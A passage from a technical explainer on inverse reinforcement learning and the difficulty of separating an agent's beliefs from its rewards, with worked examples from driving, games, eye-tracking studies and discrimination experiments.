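They also ran a second simulated animal with the estimated parameters. It chose each action about as often as the original, divided its time among the locations in the same way, and waited about as long between button presses. Two animals with somewhat different costs and beliefs can therefore behave in closely matching ways.

Daptardar and colleagues tested their method on simulated players of the firefly task. In a simple version, the player moves along a line without any observations. The researchers recovered how far each command moves the player and how random the movement is, according to the player's own model. The true values were almost always inside the 95% error bars. In the full two-dimensional version, they recovered three similar parameters, two for steering and one for noise, and their estimates of the player's changing beliefs were also close. But all these parameters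 describe the player's model of movement, so the tests don't show that the method can recover an unknown reward.

Kwon and colleagues' method is meant to recover rewards too. When they used 500 simulated attempts to reach a firefly, each with 5 to 15 time points, the estimated parameters closely matched the true ones. With less data, the peak of the likelihood was further from the true values. People and animals repeat this task hundreds of times, so 500 attempts is realistic.

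In all of these tests, the researchers drew the simulated agent from the same family they then searched. Suppose an analyst builds a family of drivers who all have a 1% prior and read cues correctly, differing only in their cost ratios. The method would recover the cost ratio of every driver simulated from this family. A real driver who has an evidence weight of 0.5 and brakes at a likelihood ratio of 10 has a cost ratio of 31.3, but the method would return 9.9. More recordings would narrow the error bars without moving the estimate towards 31.3.

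Daptardar and colleagues warn that a good fit to real data doesn't show that the agent belongs to the assumed family. Like Kwon and colleagues, they left real animals for later work. Alefantis and colleagues studied people and monkeys in the firefly task, using a regression of travel time on distance and speed. The regression can test whether players keep track of distance, but it doesn't estimate their rewards.

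*Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys* looks for goals in real behaviour. Human and monkey players used hand movements to keep an unstable cursor on a screen. They could succeed in more than one way, and individual attempts suggested that they may have been pursuing different objectives.

### How a Bayesian analyst chooses between equal fits

A Bayesian analyst can assign a probability to every pair of a reward and a belief rule, and update these probabilities on the demonstrator's choices. Rawat and Rust describe an example from cognitive science, the "Bayesian theory of mind", in which an observer treats other people as POMDP planners who may have false beliefs, and infers what they believe and want from what they do. They also describe models in which paying attention has a cost, which the analyst estimates along with the reward.

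Suppose that two pairs, $(R,f)$ and $(R',f')$, predict the same choices in every situation. The data then have the same probability under both, and Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(R,f\mid\text{data})}{P(R',f'\mid\text{data})}=\frac{P(R,f)}{P(R',f')}.$$

More data never changes the analyst's relative confidence in the two pairs. An analyst who starts out thinking one pair is ten times as likely as the other will still think so after a million choices.

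### A model fitted to real drivers

In *An Active Inference Model of Car Following* (2023), Wei, McDonald and colleagues fitted beliefs and preferences together to human driving. Drones had filmed a 175-metre stretch of highway in China, and the researchers selected 1,254 trajectories of vehicles following another vehicle without changing lanes. The trajectories averaged 14 seconds and totalled almost five hours.

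The data record vehicle positions and movements, but not where drivers looked. From these, Wei and colleagues calculated the distance to the vehicle ahead, its relative speed, and how quickly its image grew in the driver's view. In the model, every driver observes all three at every moment, even while looking in the mirror. The model also leaves out the other vehicles on the road, though the researchers acknowledge that drivers watch them. Differences between what drivers saw and what the model includes could therefore explain some of their choices.

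Active inference is a theory that people act to reach preferred states and to reduce their uncertainty. In this model, the preferred states serve as a reward. The simulated driver updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and plans up to three seconds ahead. Training jointly estimates the driver's preferred states, planning horizon and model of the road by maximizing the probability of the recorded accelerations.

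Wei and colleagues call these parameters "fundamentally unidentifiable". As an example, they say that the training program can't distinguish a driver who wants a short gap from one who expects the gap to grow to the desired length. They therefore add a second term to the training objective:

$$\log(\text{probability of the driver's actions})+\lambda\,\log(\text{probability of the observations}).$$

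The second term is higher when the simulated driver's model of the road predicts the traffic well. A further penalty stops the model from treating observations as far too variable. If two pairs of beliefs and preferences predict the driver's actions equally well, training favours the one with the more accurate beliefs. The researchers tried values of 0.2, 1 and 4 for $\lambda$ and chose 1 as the best compromise between predicting traffic and predicting drivers.

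This is a milder form of rational expectations. It is plausible for experienced drivers on an ordinary highway, but it makes mistaken beliefs harder to detect. The fitted reward is highest at a gap of 18 metres and no difference in speed. Suppose the drivers actually prefer a gap of 25 metres but wrongly expect the vehicle ahead to pull away. The method would tend to fit a preference for shorter gaps instead of the mistaken belief.

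Wei and colleagues note that the fitted preferences agree with a theory that drivers like to keep risk at a manageable level. The preferences also agree with the data, in which drivers hold a fairly steady speed at about this distance. But a model that copies the drivers and assumes they predict traffic well would put the preferred gap near that distance anyway, so the agreement is weak evidence that the model has separated preferences from beliefs.

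The researchers compared their model with three others. One, the Intelligent Driver Model, is a formula that adjusts acceleration to approach a desired speed and gap. The other two are neural networks that learn to copy drivers, one using only the current observation and the other also using earlier ones. The researchers trained each model 15 times from different random starting points and tested it on new vehicles in the lanes used for training and on vehicles going the other way, where traffic was faster and lighter.

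| Test | Training lanes | Opposite lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the driver's next acceleration | Better than all three | Better than the formula, no significant difference from either network |
| Following the recorded path in a simulation | Better than the formula and the network with memory, worse than the network without memory | Better than the formula and the network with memory, worse than the network without memory |

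In the simulations on the training lanes, cars controlled by the formula never hit the vehicle ahead, but cars controlled by the active inference model sometimes did. Crash rates varied substantially among the model's 15 versions, even though they all learned from the same drivers.

Wei and colleagues examined one of these crashes and found that the model had underestimated the danger, probably because the training data contained no crashes. They kept the model's preferences but replaced its learned beliefs about the road with simple physics. The crashes stopped, but many more of the simulated paths strayed far from those of the real drivers.

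The manufacturer in the crossing example does much the same with an inferred cost ratio. Wei and colleagues think the paths strayed because the simple physics didn't account for how unpredictable the vehicle ahead could be. The fitted preferences may also have made up for errors in the learned beliefs, and so produced different driving once those beliefs were removed.

### Why good predictions do not validate the reward

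The network without memory matched the recorded paths more closely than any other model, even though it contains no beliefs or preferences. Accurate prediction is therefore not evidence that a model's reward is correct.

Testing on new drivers doesn't solve this problem. A model of any of the nine drivers in the previous section would make the same predictions about a tenth driver who braked at the same moments. New data from the same kind of situation can show that a model has overfitted, meaning it has learned chance patterns in its training data, but can't show which of several equivalent explanations is right.

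The opposite lanes are a better test because the traffic there is different, but a driver might have the same mistaken belief in both places. If the driver always expects the gap to widen, a model that treats that belief as a preference could still predict well in light traffic.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how far an observer can predict an AI system's behaviour in new situations when its past behaviour only partly reveals its model of the world. It works out which actions the system might take given this uncertainty, rather than settling on one model.

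### Likelihood profiles

An analyst can calculate a likelihood profile to check whether the data favour one reward. The analyst fixes the cost ratio, adjusts everything else to fit the choices as well as possible, and records the likelihood. Repeating this for many cost ratios produces a curve. If the curve is flat, changes in the assumed beliefs can make up for changes in the cost ratio.

The profile can reveal a very different set of parameters that fits almost as well as the best one. Ordinary error bars miss this, including those of Daptardar and colleagues, who calculate them from how sharply the likelihood curves around the best fit.

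For example, take the softmax driver from the section on prior beliefs, who has a 1% prior and a cost ratio of 9.9. Suppose the analyst records 400 encounters, 100 at each of the likelihood ratios 1, 10, 30 and 100. The analyst assumes that the driver reads cues correctly and that the temperature is constant, but doesn't know its value.

If the analyst also assumes the correct prior, the 95% range for the cost ratio runs from about 7.5 to 13. If the prior is unknown, the profile falls so slowly above 9.9 that the analyst has at most an even chance of excluding any higher ratio, however large. The analyst would need about 550 encounters to have an even chance of excluding a ratio of 99.9.

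### Refitting with another belief rule

A steep profile can still be misleading, because it depends on the assumptions behind the fit. In this example, the profile falls only because the analyst assumes softmax choice. If the analyst instead attributes the driver's mistakes to random misjudgements of the cues, the profile is completely flat, even after a million encounters.

The analyst should therefore repeat the fit with a different belief rule and see how much the reward changes. In the crossing example, the versions with evidence weights of 1 and 0.5 fit the braking equally well, so the analyst should report both cost ratios. If one version had fitted much worse, the analyst could have rejected it. If both had given similar ratios, the choice between them would not have mattered much, although an untried rule might still give a different ratio.

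Wei and colleagues trained versions of their model that favoured accurate beliefs to different degrees. Comparing the preferred gap across those versions would show how much the 18-metre figure depends on that setting. Comparing it across the 15 random starting points would show whether equally good fits imply different driver preferences.

Sometimes the belief rule differs between parts of the same dataset. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) considers people who overlook something while demonstrating a task to a robot, then give extra demonstrations that target what they overlooked. Standard IRL pools all the demonstrations and assumes the person paid attention in the same way throughout. This can make someone who forgot about a fragile vase in half of the demonstrations seem to care only moderately about it. The 2026 method assumes one reward for all the demonstrations but a separate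 pattern of attention for each set, with low attention to whatever the person seemed to overlook at first. The method still depends on correctly identifying what the person overlooked, since someone who didn't care about the vase might have given the same first demonstrations.

If several rewards pass these checks, the analyst can report all of them. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, recommends this even for problems that don't involve beliefs. His example is a radar that adapts to a drone's movements. Many utility functions would explain the radar's responses, so he considers a single best estimate of little use. He instead finds a set of functions that fit and uses them to predict a range of responses to the drone's next move.

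## Evidence that separates beliefs from rewards

An analyst can't tell which belief rule a demonstrator uses by refitting models to the same record. An analyst who can run experiments could, for example, change the stakes by a known amount, ask the demonstrator what they believe, correct their beliefs or watch them in a new setting.

### Paying drivers for their mistakes

An experimenter puts the driver from the crossing example in a simulator, where the driver starts braking once the cues reach a likelihood ratio of 10. The experimenter then announces a £50 penalty for each failure to brake for a pedestrian who crosses, and the driver's threshold falls to 5. When the experimenter replaces that penalty with a £5 charge for each needless stop, the threshold rises to 20.

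Write $o$ for the driver's prior odds, and measure the losses $L$ and $c$ in pounds. If the driver reads cues correctly, and a pound is worth the same to them whether or not the pedestrian crosses, the three thresholds give

$$10\,o=\frac{c}{L},\qquad 5\,o=\frac{c}{L+50},\qquad 20\,o=\frac{c+5}{L}.$$

Dividing the first equation by the second gives $(L+50)/L=2$, so $L$ is £50. Dividing the third by the first gives $(c+5)/c=2$, so $c$ is £5. The first equation then gives prior odds of $5/(10\times 50)=0.01$. The cost ratio is 10, and the driver expects about one pedestrian in a hundred to cross.

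Payments can separate beliefs from rewards, which longer records can't do, because the experimenter knows how large the payments are. An analyst who proposes a different prior can rescale the driver's own losses to compensate, but can't rescale a £50 penalty. Both payments are necessary because the first alone shows that $L$ is £50 but doesn't determine $c$, which could be £5 with prior odds of 0.01 or £50 with prior odds of 0.1.

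The experimenter also has to measure the thresholds accurately. If the driver's second threshold is 5 but the experimenter records 5.5, the estimate of $L$ rises from £50 to £61.

These losses and expectations apply to a driver in a simulator, where failing to brake hurts nobody. The same driver may have a much higher cost ratio on a real street. The payments could also change how carefully the driver interprets the cues, which would alter the belief rule partway through the experiment.

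### An unknown evidence weight

If the driver has an unknown evidence weight $w$, each likelihood ratio in the equations is raised to the power $w$. The same three thresholds then give

$$L=\frac{50}{2^w-1},\qquad c=\frac{5}{2^w-1},\qquad o=\frac{1}{10\times 10^{w}}.$$

There are now four unknowns and three equations, so the experimenter needs one more payment level. The last column of the table shows where each driver would start braking if the penalty for a missed pedestrian were £150.

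| Evidence weight | $L$ | $c$ | Prior odds | Threshold with a £150 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | £121 | £12.07 | 0.032 | 2.0 |
| 1 | £50 | £5 | 0.01 | 2.5 |
| 2 | £16.67 | £1.67 | 0.001 | 3.2 |

A fourth threshold of 2.5 would show that the weight is 1. The values in that column differ only slightly, so mismeasuring the threshold by about a quarter could lead the experimenter to choose the wrong row.

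The cost ratio is 10 in every row only because the first two payments happened to move the threshold by the same factor. If the £5 charge had raised the threshold to 15 instead of 20, the cost ratio would be 5.4 for a weight of 0.5 and 4.2 for a weight of 2.

### Changing the prior instead

Suppose the experimenter keeps the stakes the same but doubles the odds of a crossing, and the driver learns this and believes it. A driver who reads cues correctly now needs only half as much evidence, so the threshold falls from 10 to 5. This happens whether the cost ratio is 1 or 1,000, so the experimenter learns nothing new about the reward.

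Doubling a driver's prior odds can reveal something about the evidence weight, because the threshold would fall to 2.5 for a driver with a weight of 0.5 but only to 7.1 for a driver with a weight of 2. Without the payments, the cost ratio would remain unknown because the driver's original prior odds are unknown.

Giving the driver a known prior is more useful than multiplying an unknown one. If the driver accepts the known prior and reads cues correctly, the threshold determines the cost ratio without any payments.

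### Tennis players who want to win

In some games the analyst can take the reward as given and work out the beliefs. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025) studied how professional players choose between serving to the receiver's left, right or body. In a Nash equilibrium, a server who mixes these directions should have the same chance of winning the service game whichever serving strategy they follow. If one strategy won more often, the server should use it more.

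The data contradict this. The researchers calculated each server's best strategy by dynamic programming, which values a serve by what could happen later in the game. Most elite servers would have won significantly more often with that strategy than with the mixture they used.

Rawat and Rust say these choices can reveal beliefs about how each serve direction changes the chance of moving from one score to the next.

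For example, suppose a tennis player would win more often by serving to the left but keeps serving to the body. If the player cares only about winning, they must overrate the body serve or underrate the left one. But they might know exactly how well each serve works and avoid the left one because it hurts their sore shoulder. An analyst who assumes that winning is the only reward will wrongly attribute that choice to a false belief.

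The assumption is easier to defend in professional tennis than almost anywhere else. For the driver at the crossing, no score shows how much a delay matters compared with a collision.

### Asking drivers what they noticed

The most direct way to learn what someone believes is to ask them. Researchers who study drivers often use the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, in which they pause a drive, hide the other road users and ask the driver where those road users were.

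Zhu, Misu and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Driver Situation Awareness Prediction using Human Visual Sensory and Memory Mechanism*, used data from 44 people who wore eye-tracking glasses while they watched a video of a drive and moved a steering wheel and pedals to match it. The video paused at eight intersections. At each pause, participants saw the same scene with its vehicles and pedestrians removed, and matched the missing objects to numbered locations. Each participant matched 28 objects across the eight pauses, which gave 1,232 answers in total.

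Participants were unaware of 55.8% of the objects, so always predicting "not aware" would be right 55.8% of the time. The researchers compared this baseline with several ways of predicting awareness from the ten seconds before each pause.

| What the prediction used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Always "not aware" | 55.8% |
| Whether gaze stayed within 2.5 degrees of the object for more than 120 milliseconds | 54.9% |
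| A trained program that detects fixations | 64.4% |
| Distance between gaze and object, plus the object's size, position and time in view | 62.0% |
| The same, plus properties such as the object's movement and contrast | 69.9% |
| All of these, plus peripheral vision and a limit on short-term memory | 72.4% |

The simple fixation rule did slightly worse than ignoring gaze altogether, but gaze could still be informative, because the rule may only have used a bad cutoff. When Zhu and colleagues varied the cutoff, the rule ranked an object the driver had noticed above one they had missed about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With object properties and peripheral vision included, the figure was 77%.

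Much of the improvement in accuracy came from information about the objects. A pedestrian walking across the car's path is easier to notice than a parked car, wherever the driver looks. The memory limit raised accuracy by less than a percentage point, about 11 of the 1,232 answers. The 72.4% may also be slightly too high, because the researchers chose one setting of their models by its accuracy on the test data.

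Some of the wrong answers may also have come from drivers who were aware of the object. Zhu and colleagues point out that an object might cross from one numbered area into another just before the pause, so a driver who had seen it could put it in the wrong area.

The answers leave out the most important number for reward inference, which is how likely the driver thought the pedestrian was to cross. Knowing that a driver remembered a pedestrian helps determine the memory part of the belief rule, but the driver could have put the chance of a crossing at 1% or 20%. The participants' choices didn't help either, because the car followed the video whatever they did with the pedals. A better experiment would let people drive, pause the drive just after they decide whether to brake, and ask them for the probability that the pedestrian will cross.

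### Measuring awareness without stopping the drive

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) object in *Quantitative Evaluation of Driver's Situation Awareness in Virtual Driving Through Eye* that such questionnaires interrupt the task and are hard to use on real roads. Pausing could also change drivers' behaviour by teaching them to memorise the scene, though the comparison group in the motorcycle experiments suggests that this effect may be small, at least in a simulator.

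Jiang and colleagues had fourteen volunteers each drive a virtual route four times and calculated awareness scores from their eye movements alone. How often drivers shifted their gaze and how long they looked at things did not correlate significantly with how well they drove, but the awareness scores did, with the strongest correlation at about 0.7.

These scores probably don't measure awareness. The virtual road had no pedestrians or traffic lights, and "driving well" meant accelerating and braking gently while trying to keep to 40 km/h, which a distracted driver could also do. The researchers also did not ask drivers what they had noticed, so they couldn't compare the scores with anyone's actual awareness.

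Another approach is to have other people judge what a driver is aware of. In *MAAD* (Gopinath, Rosman and colleagues, 2021), 23 people watched driving videos while a precise eye tracker recorded their gaze, and annotators then estimated the viewers' awareness from where they had looked. These estimates give a program many examples to learn from without interrupting anyone.

But the annotators had only the gaze and the scene, which are both already in the observation record. Their labels add an opinion about how looking leads to awareness. Gopinath and colleagues also train their model on the assumption that people are aware of whatever they are looking at and that awareness fades gradually afterwards. These assumptions are reasonable for a warning system. But an analyst who used the results to infer rewards would be assuming how looking leads to belief rather than measuring it, and would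 probably classify a driver as aware of a motorcycle that the driver looked straight at but did not perceive.

### Do people act on the beliefs they report?

Even an honest answer may not describe the belief behind a choice. *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, 2008) reports an experiment in which people played 14 two-player games, with three possible actions per player, and stated how likely they thought their opponents were to choose each action. On average, people did not choose the action that would have earned them the most if their stated beliefs were right in almost half of the games, compared with about two thirds if they had chosen at random.

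The researchers think people saw the games differently in the two tasks, paying more attention to their opponents' incentives when stating beliefs than when choosing actions. Asking about beliefs had mostly insignificant effects on later choices, so the questions don't seem to have caused the mismatch between people's stated beliefs and their choices.

A similar mismatch would distort the crossing example. Suppose a driver acts on a prior of 1% but says 3% when a researcher asks them to think about it. The driver brakes at a likelihood ratio of 10 and reads cues correctly, so the true cost ratio is 9.9. An analyst who uses the stated prior will calculate 3.2.

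An analyst could treat the stated belief as a noisy measurement and estimate the acted-on belief separately. But this requires an assumption about how the two differ. If people always state higher probabilities than they act on, averaging over more answers won't remove the error.

### Paying for honest answers

Experimenters often pay people for accurate beliefs to encourage them to think carefully and answer honestly. A common scheme starts with a prize and subtracts an amount proportional to the square of the error. If somebody reports a probability $r$ that an event will happen, the squared error is $(1-r)^2$ if it happens and $r^2$ if it doesn't. A person who wants to maximise their average payment should report the probability they believe.

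This breaks down when money is worth more in one state than another. Let $p$ be the person's true belief, and let a pound be worth $k$ times as much if the event happens. The best report is then

$$r=\frac{kp}{kp+1-p}.$$

In Tsakas's example, if the woman thinks her paralysed husband has a 75% chance of recovery, and money would be worth three times as much to her if he recovered, the payment scheme encourages her to report 90%. Her paid answers, like her insurance decisions, therefore don't separate her beliefs from how much money is worth to her in each outcome.

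Tsakas proposes asking her about a proxy, which is something related to her husband's recovery that she doesn't care about once she knows whether he has recovered. For example, a hospital might randomly give half of its patients a new drug and the other half an old one, without telling anybody who got which. She cares whether her husband walks again, but not which drug he received.

The researcher can offer her prizes that depend on both the recovery and the drug. Suppose she is indifferent between these two offers:

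- a prize if he recovers and received the new drug
- the same prize if he recovers and a lottery with a 60% chance of success comes up

She can win either prize only if he recovers, so money is worth the same to her in both offers. Her indifference shows that she thinks 60% of the patients who recover will have received the new drug. Suppose similar offers that pay only if he stays paralysed give a figure of 20% for the patients who stay paralysed.

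These two numbers alone don't determine her belief about the recovery, but she also knows that half of all patients get the new drug. If $p$ is the chance she gives to recovery, then

$$0.6\,p+0.2\,(1-p)=0.5,$$

so $p$ is 75%. The researcher has found her belief without learning how much she values money in either state.

The proxy has to be informative, because if she thought the drugs worked equally well, both conditional answers would be 50% and the equation would hold for every $p$. When the two answers are close together, small errors in them can greatly change the implied chance of recovery. Answers of 52% and 44% also imply a 75% chance, but changing the first to 53% lowers it to 67%. She must also have no preference between the drugs, which may be false if the new one has side effects.

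### When false beliefs look like tastes

Economists who study discrimination also have to separate beliefs from preferences. An employer who offers less to one group may dislike its members or expect them to be less productive. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2025), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, show that researchers who assume employers' expectations are correct can mistake those expectations for dislike. Of the 105 empirical studies of discrimination reviewed in the paper, 49 tested whether it came from preferences or beliefs, but only seven tested whether those beliefs were wrong.

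An experiment by Bohren and colleagues shows how this can affect the conclusions. The figures here come from the 2020 revision of their working paper, first released in 2019. They recruited people from the US and India to act as workers and answer 50 maths questions. Another 577 people acted as employers. Each employer saw 20 worker profiles, which listed age, gender, nationality and details such as favourite film, and stated the most they would pay to hire each worker.

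The experimenters then selected one profile and drew a random wage. If the employer's offer was higher, the employer paid the random wage and earned one cent for each question the worker had answered correctly. Employers therefore did best by offering the most they were willing to pay, because the offer determined whether they hired the worker but not the wage they paid.

If employers are willing to pay the score they expect from a worker, plus or minus an amount for personal taste, then the gap in offers between two groups is the gap in expected scores plus the gap in taste. The table shows what an analyst would infer about taste if they used the actual scores or the scores employers said they expected.

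| Gap, in cents or questions | Indian minus American workers | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| Offers | +2.14 | +1.05 |
| Actual scores | −0.65 | +3.32 |
| Scores that employers expected | +2.72 | +1.89 |
| Inferred taste, assuming correct beliefs | +2.79 | −2.27 |
| Inferred taste, using reported beliefs | −0.58 | −0.84 |

Employers wrongly expected Indian workers to score higher. An analyst who assumed these beliefs were correct would conclude that employers liked hiring Indian workers enough to give up 2.79 cents to do so. Accounting for employers' actual expectations reverses this apparent preference and shrinks the apparent preference against men by more than half.

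The researchers asked about beliefs after the first round of hiring, so the employers could have invented these expectations to justify offers they had already made. To test this, the researchers paid a randomly chosen half of the employers substantial amounts for accurate answers. That half's answers were nearly identical to those of the other employers.

The remaining taste gaps are harder to interpret. Employers who dislike risk might offer less than the score they expect, and might respond less than fully to differences between groups. This could produce small gaps of −0.58 and −0.84 without any taste. The link between reported beliefs and offers was weak, with correlations between 0.10 and 0.15. The reports explain the average difference between groups much better than they explain individual employers' offers.

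### Correcting the beliefs

Bohren and colleagues next told the employers each group's actual average score and had them make offers to 10 more workers. If a false belief caused the discrimination, correcting it should change the offers, but an employer acting on dislike has no such reason to change them.

The extra amount that employers offered Indian workers fell from 2.14 cents to 1.07. After adjusting for the workers' other characteristics and for differences between employers, it fell from 1.99 cents to 0.36. The gap between men and women grew from 1.05 cents to 1.69, although the evidence for this change was weaker without those adjustments. Employers had underestimated how much better the men had done, so more accurate beliefs widened the gap.

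These changes support the conclusion that false beliefs caused much of the original gap. They don't precisely measure the remaining taste, because the researchers didn't ask about beliefs again. If employers had fully accepted the new figures and had the small taste against Indian workers that their earlier reports implied, they would have offered Indian workers about 1.2 cents less than Americans, but they still offered Indian workers more. Perhaps they only partly believed the figures, or the earlier estimate of their taste was wrong.

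Bohren and colleagues acknowledge that some employers may also have changed their offers because they thought the experimenters wanted them to. An analyst who corrects a belief should therefore measure it before and after the correction.

### Showing more of the same evidence

The researchers' other method is to vary how much evidence people see. Suppose an employer hires anyone whose expected productivity, given their test results, is above some minimum. The employer requires members of a particular group to score 7.3 if they take one test, or to average 6.75 if they take two tests of the same kind.

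In their model, productivity and test errors follow bell curves, and the required average after $x$ tests is

$$u+\frac{D}{x},$$

where $u$ is the employer's minimum productivity and $D$ reflects the employer's beliefs about the group. As evidence accumulates, the beliefs matter less. The two requirements give $u+D=7.3$ and $u+D/2=6.75$, so $D$ is 1.1 and $u$ is 6.2. If the employer's minimum for another group is 6, the analyst can conclude that the employer holds the first group to a higher standard.

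The method doesn't identify the individual beliefs. $D$ is the same whether the employer thinks the group's average productivity is 4, or thinks it is 3.45 and considers the tests more informative relative to how much productivity varies within the group.

More evidence helps here because Bohren and colleagues assume the employer's reward rises linearly with productivity. Replacing one prior with another would require a nonlinear reward, which the model rules out. Longer records didn't separate the driver's prior from the cost ratio because the crossing example has only two states and nothing limits how $L$ compares with $c$. Extra glimpses of the pedestrian only change how the driver reaches a combined likelihood ratio of 10.

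The extra evidence also has to be of the same type. If it were a degree instead of another test, the employer might have different beliefs about how informative degrees are for each group, which would add unknowns.

### Watching people in two environments

An analyst can also keep the reward the same and change what actions lead to. Cao and colleagues prove that for softmax demonstrators with a known temperature, behavior in two environments determines the reward up to a constant. The reward must be the same in both environments, but the probabilities of what happens next, or the discount factors, must differ enough.

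In the section on expertise, every choice of state values $V$ gave a different reward that fitted the same behaviour. A second environment limits that choice, because the reward it implies must match the first. If $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the transition probabilities, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ the policies, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ the unknown state values, then with the same discount factor in both environments,

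$$\tau\log\frac{\pi_1(a\mid s)}{\pi_2(a\mid s)}=\gamma\sum_{s'}T_1(s,a,s')V_1(s')-\gamma\sum_{s'}T_2(s,a,s')V_2(s')-V_1(s)+V_2(s).$$

There is one equation for each state-action pair and two unknown values for each state, so 10 states and 3 actions give 30 equations for 20 unknowns. The environments are different enough if these equations leave only a constant undetermined. Cao and colleagues note that if the environments barely differ, small errors in the estimated policies or transition probabilities can cause large errors in the reward.

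A small example shows how the second environment helps. In the platform game, let $W$ be the value of landing the jump and $F$ the penalty for falling, both unknown. An experimenter varies the points for taking the bridge until the player is indifferent between the bridge and the jump. When the jump succeeds 60% of the time, this happens at 2 points. In an easier version where it succeeds 90% of the time, it happens at 8 points. So

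$$0.6W-0.4F=2,\qquad 0.9W-0.1F=8,$$

and both $W$ and $F$ are 10. One version alone would have allowed many combinations.

This calculation uses the player's beliefs about the jump, not its real success rate. The theorem makes the same assumption. Cao and colleagues suggest estimating the transition probabilities by counting which states follow each action, and assume the demonstrator plans with those probabilities.

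People are especially likely to have wrong beliefs about an environment that an experimenter has just changed. Suppose the player in the easier version hasn't noticed how much easier it is, and thinks the jump succeeds 80% of the time. With $W$ and $F$ both equal to 10, the player is indifferent at 6 points instead of 8. An analyst who assumes the player believes the success rate is 90% will conclude that landing is worth 7.3 points and falling loses only 6.

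If the analyst doesn't know the demonstrator's beliefs, each new environment adds more unknowns than it removes. With 10 states and 3 actions, there are 30 rewards, or 29 unknowns after allowing for an additive constant. Each environment supplies 20 independent choice probabilities, so two environments supply 40, which can be enough to determine the rewards if the beliefs are known. But if the beliefs are unknown, each environment also adds as many as 270 unknown transition probabilities.

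The crossing example has the same problem on a smaller scale. Observing a driver's braking threshold on a second street adds one equation but also one unknown, the driver's prior for that street.

Additional environments can still expose a mistake. Suppose the experimenter adds a third version of the platform game in which the jump succeeds 75% of the time, and the player judges those odds correctly. Using the wrong values, the analyst predicts that the player will be indifferent at 4 points, but the player is indifferent at 5. The mismatch shows that something in the assumptions is wrong, but not which version the player misjudged.

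Asking the player how often they expect to land each jump could help. If the answers for the first and third versions are reliable, the analyst can use them to recover the correct values of 10 and 10. The player's choices in the second version then show that they believed the jump would succeed 80% of the time.
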